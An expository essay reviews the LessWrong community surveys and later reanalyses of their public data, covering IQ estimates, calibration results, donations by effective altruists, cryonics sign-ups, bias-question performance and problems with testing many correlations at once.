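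In 2013 Yvain asked which test people had taken. The 101 who named a reputable one averaged 139, and he declared that the numbers should be presumed accurate. Ten years later he changed his mind. In *The Mystery Of Internet Survey IQs* (2023), writing as Scott Alexander, he compared the 2014 LessWrong survey with one by Clearer Thinking, a project run by Spencer Greenberg, whose participants had taken actual cognitive tests. He found three reasons for the high numbers:

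- The website he had used matched SAT percentiles directly to IQ percentiles. The two tests correlate at only about 0.8, so a group with very high SAT scores should have a less extreme average IQ. A better conversion lowered the LessWrong estimate from 140 to 132.
- People who remembered their SAT score did better on the Clearer Thinking tests than the sample as a whole, averaging 116 against 110.
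- Participants who said they had taken an IQ test reported an average of 131 but scored 114. Their reports put them in roughly the right order, except that above about 140 a higher claim no longer went with a higher score.

Yvain settled on an IQ estimate of about 128 for LessWrong readers. He admitted that this was partly guesswork, since he had judged by eye what their level of education implied about their IQ.

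*The average rationalist IQ is about 122*, a LessWrong post from 2024, argued that he had not gone far enough. The median SAT score in 2014 was 2.42 standard deviations above average. Multiplying that by the correlation of 0.8 gives 1.93, or an IQ of 129. People who remember their scores average six points higher than the rest, and subtracting those points gives 123. Alternatively, subtracting the 17-point gap between claimed and tested IQ from the reported 138 gives 121.

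Most of the replies concerned the multiplication by 0.8. It is correct for a group selected by SAT score, because such a group includes people who did better on the SAT than their IQ would predict. But LessWrong did not select its readers that way. If the site attracts people with high general ability, which raises both scores, there is no reason to shrink the number, and the calculation gives 130 without the multiplication. The post's author replied that the same reasoning gives an absurd result for height, which correlates weakly with IQ. Treating the readers' above-average height as a product of their IQ would make them impossibly intelligent. A critic answered that this result shows only that readers were not selected purely for IQ and that most of them are men.

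The critics have the stronger argument, but nobody knows how far to shrink the estimate, because nobody knows what LessWrong selects for. The SAT scores support any estimate from about 123 to 130, including Yvain's 128. The six-point deduction is also doubtful, because he had expected this bias to matter less in a sample where most people did well. Another commenter questioned the Clearer Thinking scale, because Greenberg had set it by assuming that his participants were as able as other people with the same education.

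The 2024 post also calculated an average for each survey and found that the estimates clustered around 122. Their agreement adds little support, because the author made the same deductions each time from answers that barely changed after 2011. Yvain's 2011 argument about stable results had the same weakness. An average in the 120s is more believable than 138, but no one gave a representative sample of LessWrong readers a supervised test.

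### One calibration question a year

Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. A well-calibrated person is right about half the time when they are 50% sure. Poor calibration was awkward for a site about reasoning, and Yvain measured it in every survey from 2009 to 2014.

At first Yvain asked respondents for the date of one historical event and how confident they were in their answer. In 2009 the event was Edison's lightbulb patent. On average, respondents gave themselves a 27% chance of being within five years, and 30% of them were. In 2011 they had to date Newton's *Principia*. Their average confidence was 34% and 42% were right, so they were underconfident. He thought they had done significantly better than the general public, although his comparison came from a different set of questions.

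The 2012 question asked for the year Thomas Bayes was born, to within 20 years. Many LessWrong readers admire the theorem on updating probabilities that is named after him. Respondents who were about 50% sure of their answer were right 17% of the time, and Yvain called the results atrocious. He checked about 210 people with at least two years in the community and 100 karma, and they had done just as badly. A commenter who cleaned the data again found several errors in his table but still got 17% for those who were about 50% sure.

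Three quarters of respondents guessed that Bayes was born in 1710 or later, but he was born in 1701. Yvain wondered whether the question was a bad one, and commenters explained why it might be. Bayes would have been 62 when his famous essay was published posthumously, so anyone who roughly knew its date and imagined an author in his thirties would have placed his birth decades too late.

One objection applied to every year's question, however good. More than a thousand people had answered, but they had all answered the same single question. People seem overconfident on a question that is harder than it looks and underconfident on one that is easier than it looks. Someone who is right on half of all the questions they feel 50% sure about can still be wrong on this one, and if the question misleads everybody in the same way, nearly all such people will be wrong. The 17% therefore doesn't show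 that any of them would get only 17 out of 100 such questions right.

In 2013 Yvain asked for the population of Europe, and respondents who were about 50% sure of their answers were right 15% of the time. He took this as proof that the bad result in 2012 had not been a fluke. Two bad results are more worrying than one, but they came from only two questions.

He asked ten calibration questions in the 2014 survey. In *2014 Survey Results* he reported that respondents were far too unsure on the easy questions and far too sure on the hard ones. On the last question, about the best-selling computer game, those who were 100% sure were right 44% of the time. He again called the results horrible and said that veterans of the site did no better than newcomers.

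A commenter who combined the ten questions found milder overconfidence than Yvain had. Adding up each person's stated probabilities gives the number of questions they expected to get right. For the 1141 people in the analysis, this averaged 4.79, but they got an average of 4.40 right, so they were overconfident by about four percentage points per question. This measure can show less overconfidence than Yvain's because overconfidence on one question can cancel underconfidence on another. The overall gap was 0.39 questions, compared with 0.14 for people with at least 1000 karma and 0.15 for those who had attended a CFAR workshop. However, the link between closer ties to LessWrong and lower overconfidence was weak, and removing the computer game question would have almost eliminated the high-karma group's overconfidence.

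The answers to individual questions support the objection from 2012. Respondents were on average 75% sure of their answer about the Norse god known as the All-Father, and 87% were right. They were 22% sure of their answer about the computer game, and 7% were right. Yvain would have found LessWrong readers underconfident by 12 points if he had asked only about the god in 2014, but overconfident by 15 if he had asked only about the game.

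## What others found in the released data

Readers could check Yvain's IQ and calibration figures because he had released the answers. gwern, an essayist who once considered taking over the survey, keeps copies of the 2009 to 2014 files on a personal website, alongside statistical essays that use them. The essays include code that loads the files directly from the archive, so anyone can rerun an analysis or change a step. The archive also makes it easier to pool several years, which helps with rare answers, such as being signed up for cryonics, which 64 people reported in 2014.

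### What effective altruists gave

Effective altruism is a movement that urges people to give generously and to choose charities by how much good they do. The online critic su3su2u1 wrote that, according to a LessWrong survey, the median effective altruist gave nothing. Yvain replied that he was giving 10% of his salary, about $5,000 a year, but that five years earlier he would have written excitedly about the movement and entered $0 on the survey.

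gwern tested both claims in *LWer Effective Altruism donations, 2013–2014*. To avoid counting anyone twice, gwern dropped everyone in the 2014 file who had taken an earlier survey. That left 2253 rows, 1547 of them from 2013. (Yvain said he had released 1480 people's answers that year, and gwern does not explain the other 67.) The median gift was $100 among people who called themselves effective altruists and $42.50 among those who did not.

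So su3su2u1 was wrong about the median. The medians of $0 in the published results were for gifts to particular causes, such as CFAR and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's AI safety organisation. su3su2u1 may have read one of these by mistake.

The gap looks much larger in averages. In his 2013 results, Yvain reported that effective altruists gave $2503 on average and everyone else $523. A few very large gifts can raise the average far above the median, as a reader of *2014 Survey Results* showed. Among people who gave, the natural logarithms of the 2014 gifts roughly followed a bell curve with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2. In such a distribution, the median gift is e^6, about $400, but the average is e^8, about $3,000. The largest gift in gwern's pooled file was $110,000. Among the 412 effective altruists Yvain averaged, one gift of that size would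 raise the average by $267 and barely affect the median.

gwern therefore used a test that compares only the ranking of gifts. Chance would produce a difference as large as the one observed about once in 20 million tries, but the estimated shift between the groups was only $20. To allow for age and income, gwern then fitted this equation:

ln(1 + gift) = −2.06 + 1.27 × EA + 0.04 × active + 0.094 × age + 0.32 × ln(1 + income)

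Here `EA` is 1 for people who call themselves effective altruists, and `active` is 1 for those who take part in the movement's community. Adding 1.27 to a logarithm multiplies the original number by about 3.6, which gwern rounded down to 3. Given the standard error, the multiplier could plausibly be anywhere from 1.7 to 7.4.

This estimate comes from only 347 people. The question about taking part was new in 2014, and the software drops any row with a blank, so nobody from 2013 was included. Effective altruists also gave more in a second model, which could handle blanks and kept all 2253 rows. The logarithm makes the step from $0 to $100 count twice as much as the step from $100 to $1,000, so the factor of three may mostly mean that effective altruists were more likely to give anything at all.

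gwern doubted that the factor would last. The sample had hardly any older effective altruists, and if people who give more at 20 give the same as everyone else by 50, when gifts are far larger, the movement has achieved little. Cause and effect could also run the other way. One respondent in 2013 agreed with the movement's ideas but had given nothing that year, and decided for that reason not to claim the label.

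Yvain was right that older and richer people gave more. But this explains the low median only if effective altruists were younger or poorer than other respondents, and gwern did not report average ages or incomes for the two groups.

### Lower odds, more sign-ups

Yvain found the puzzle from the 2011 answers again in later surveys. People with closer ties to LessWrong gave cryonics worse odds, yet signed up more often. *Rationalists are less credulous but better at taking ideas seriously* (2014) used the 2013 survey to compare 93 newcomers (no karma and less than six months in the community) with 134 veterans (more than 1000 karma and over two years). On average, newcomers gave a frozen person a 21% chance of revival and veterans 15%, an only marginally significant difference. None of the newcomers had signed up, compared with 13% of the veterans. The 2012 survey showed the same pattern.

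Yvain's explanation was that veterans had learned to act on their conclusions. He imagined a badly run lottery that sells ten $1 tickets for a $1 million prize. One man works out that a ticket is worth far more than it costs and finds this interesting, but buys none. Another does the same sum and buys all ten, though he need not be more optimistic about winning than the first.

Mitchell Porter, another user, objected that the averages might combine two kinds of veteran. Porter used a reader's breakdown of the public answers from people with at least 1000 karma to calculate that veterans who had signed up for cryonics gave it a 26% chance of working on average, compared with 12% for those who had not, so the veterans who signed up were mostly not the ones who doubted it.

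That weakens Yvain's story, but 26% is not far above the newcomers' 21%, and no newcomer had signed up. Commenters offered simpler reasons for this:

- Newcomers had been around for an average of 1.3 months, and were probably younger and had less money.
- LessWrong promotes cryonics, so people who stay may sign up because their friends do. Someone replied that this left the lower odds unexplained.
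- People who take odd ideas seriously may be more likely to stay on the site, in which case the site didn't teach them to.

One commenter defended Yvain's use of karma to define the groups. Another replied that karma measures what LessWrong users want more of, and that users even award it for filling in the survey.

Age could explain some of the difference in the odds given for cryonics working. The Brain Preservation Foundation's post *Average Probability of Cryonics Working in LessWrong Survey* split the 2014 respondents at the median age of 26. The older half had a median estimate of 7%, compared with 10% for the whole sample.

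gwern set out to settle the matter in *LessWrong and cryonics* by pooling all five of Yvain's surveys, 3920 rows in total. Matching the columns took some work. The question about time in the community had to go because people had typed their answers in too many formats. gwern then wrote two main models. In one, karma affects people's estimate of the odds, and only the estimate affects whether they sign up. The other adds a direct link from karma to signing up. If Yvain was right, the second should fit better.

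gwern never finished. The essay contains code for the models but no results from them, and it ends with a to-do list that includes age. It does give correlations for the roughly 2500 people who answered all three questions. Here "sign-up" is a scale running from firm refusal to being signed up:

| Pair | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Estimated odds and sign-up | 0.27 |
| Karma and sign-up | 0.06 |
| Karma and estimated odds | −0.04 |

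These are enough for a rough version of the test. The correlation between karma and sign-up among people who give the same odds is

(0.059 + 0.274 × 0.041) / √((1 − 0.274²)(1 − 0.041²)) ≈ 0.07

The association is positive, as Yvain would predict, and too large to be chance in a sample of this size. But it accounts for only about half a percent of the variation in sign-up, and age could easily produce an effect that small.

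The data also need another check because the pooled file seems to include repeat takers, whom gwern meant to drop. It has 1,226 rows for 2014, but only 746 respondents that year had not said they were repeat takers. The same filter left 706 respondents in the donation study. One line of the code also replaces a probability of 100% with 22,026, which the next step cannot convert, so the fitted models would have left out everyone who was certain that cryonics would work.

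### Were regulars less biased?

CFAR published its analysis of that year's bias questions in December 2012. About 1100 people had answered at least one. The analyst combined karma, time in the community, reading of the Sequences, use of the site and meetup attendance into a single measure of ties to LessWrong, then compared the top and bottom thirds.

| Question | Earlier study | All respondents | Weakest ties | Strongest ties |
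|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzle, correct | 13% | 46% | 31% | 58% |
| Would wait 60 days for $75 rather than take $55 now | about 47% | 92% | 90% | 93% |
| Hospital problem, correct | 22% | 84% | 75% | 93% |
| Chose the migraine drug that a decoy made less attractive | – | 49% | 44% | 57% |
| Redwood height, pull of the random number | 0.55 | 0.14 (US only) | 0.09 | 0.17 |

In the logic puzzle, Jack is looking at Anne and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not, and the question is whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one. The answer is yes whether or not Anne is married, but most people say there is no way to tell. The hospital problem is whether a large or a small hospital has more days on which over 60% of babies born are girls. The small one does, because small samples vary more.

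The figures in the last row are slopes. A slope of 0.14 means that drawing a number 100 higher raised the average guess by 14 feet. The earlier study did not make it obvious that its number was random, so a fairer comparison is with studies that did, which found slopes of around 0.3.

Adjusting for test scores barely reduced the gaps between regulars and others. The gap on the logic puzzle, for example, fell from 27 points to 24. Intelligence therefore probably doesn't explain the gaps, but the analyst named other possibilities, including that regulars already knew the standard tricks. One reader thought the logic puzzle had appeared on LessWrong before. Other readers said "unmarried" might not cover Anne if she were divorced or widowed, or that regulars had worked out the cost of the migraine drug. The drug prevented 20 more migraines a year for an extra $250, or $12.50 each, which is a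 good price for avoiding three hours of severe pain.

Another reader suspected that regulars had just tried harder, and checked this against the public file. People who got the logic puzzle right left an average of 16.7 questions blank, compared with 17.7 for those who got it wrong, but the difference was not significant.

Familiarity with the tricks is the more serious problem. It would help most on the logic puzzle and the hospital problem, where people who remember the puzzle would know the answer. It would help less on the redwood question, because knowing about anchoring doesn't tell anyone how tall the tree is. Closer ties made no significant difference on that question.

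### Eight hundred correlations

Ozy searched about 800 pairs of answers in 2013 and found well over 100 correlations that passed the 0.001 significance threshold. Chance should account for fewer than one of them, so nearly all should reflect some real pattern in the data. One likely exception is that taller people gave slightly lower odds to the supernatural, a correlation that did not reappear in 2014.

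A commenter recommended searching for correlations in one half of the data and testing them on the other. This wouldn't necessarily be stricter. At the usual threshold of 0.05, 800 pairs of unrelated variables would give 40 false results in the first half, and two of those would also pass in the second. Another commenter pointed out that the method is most useful for complicated predictive models and matters less for simple correlations.

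In 2014 Yvain tested whether finger lengths were related to politics, using data from a few hundred respondents who had measured their fingers. Some researchers think the ratio of the index finger to the ring finger reflects exposure to sex hormones. People with a more feminine ratio tended to be more favourable to feminism, with a correlation of 0.144 for the right hand and 0.112 for the left. Yvain was amazed and asked someone to check the result before he got too excited.

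Yvain had tested nine political questions against each hand, making 18 tests. At the 0.05 threshold, about one should be significant by chance. He found four, two for feminism and two for immigration, but a person's two hands are similar, so these are closer to two findings than four. He wrote that the feminism result had "held up", so he seems to have had it in mind beforehand, which counts in its favour. He also found it among men alone, at least for the right hand.

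A reader who tried to reproduce the finger-length results got weaker correlations. Among women, the reader found a correlation of −0.34 between the right-hand ratio and a masculinity score, where Yvain had reported −0.433. The reader also saw no clear difference between men's and women's ratios, which should be the easiest effect to detect if the ratio reflects sex hormones. The sample had few women, so the reader could have missed a small difference. The correlation of 0.144 with attitudes to feminism explains only 2% of the variation in those attitudes, and it needed confirmation from a second survey.

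Some false correlations would pass any significance test. In 2014 Yvain initially reported that calibration was related to belief in many-worlds. A reader found the same correlation, then noticed that the people with the worst calibration scores had entered near certainty as 1 or 0.99, although the form asked for percentages. This made them look very unsure of their correct answers and made their probabilities for many-worlds look tiny. Without the 30 lowest scorers, the relationship reversed. Yvain deleted the passage. Splitting the data in half would not have helped, because both halves would have contained the same mistake.

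In 2016, a reader used the public file to correct a simpler error. Commenting under *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis*, the reader responded to a claim, credited to someone's anonymous friend, that every transgender respondent was bisexual. With three lines of code, the reader found 11 trans women and 3 trans men who had answered "homosexual", and one trans man who had answered "heterosexual". The reader wondered whether the friend had excluded too many rows, and tried removing everyone with a missing or implausible age, IQ or income, which still left five homosexual trans women.

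### The Brain Preservation Foundation

Analysts outside LessWrong also used the survey data. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Interest in cryonics from the Less Wrong 2016 survey* counted 47 people who had signed up or were finishing the paperwork, out of 2565 respondents. That respondent count is lower than ingres's 3083, probably because the Foundation used the public file. The Foundation calculated that cryonics members were about 50,000 times as common among respondents as worldwide. In 2014, 4.3% of respondents had signed up, compared with 1.8% in this file, a drop that the 2016 survey's wider audience may explain.

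The Foundation found that people who had signed up for cryonics or were considering it gave it better odds than those who had rejected it, and said this contradicted an earlier, counterintuitive finding. If it meant Yvain's finding, the two don't conflict, because he had compared veterans with newcomers. Porter's figures show that among the veterans in Yvain's data, too, those who had signed up were more hopeful than those who had not.

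The Foundation then scored respondents' interest in cryonics from 0 to 5 and compared the scores across more than a dozen characteristics, including religion, profession and diet. It reported that people in India, Israel and Russia were the most interested, but ingres had counted only 24 respondents from India and 29 from Israel. The UK came last, and a commenter wondered whether this was because the British are more pessimistic about the future, though he didn't know if the evidence supported that.

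The result for income depended on the method. An ordinary correlation, which a few very large incomes can dominate, was −0.045 and not significant. A rank correlation was −0.13 and highly significant, so richer respondents seem to have been slightly less interested.

The Foundation repeated few of the survey's caveats. It did write "if the LW survey data is to be believed", publish its code, and suggest that age might explain why people with PhDs were less interested in cryonics. But it did not mention self-selection, although people who care about cryonics may be more willing to finish a long survey that asks about it. It also did not warn readers that, with so many comparisons, some differences between small groups would be due to chance.
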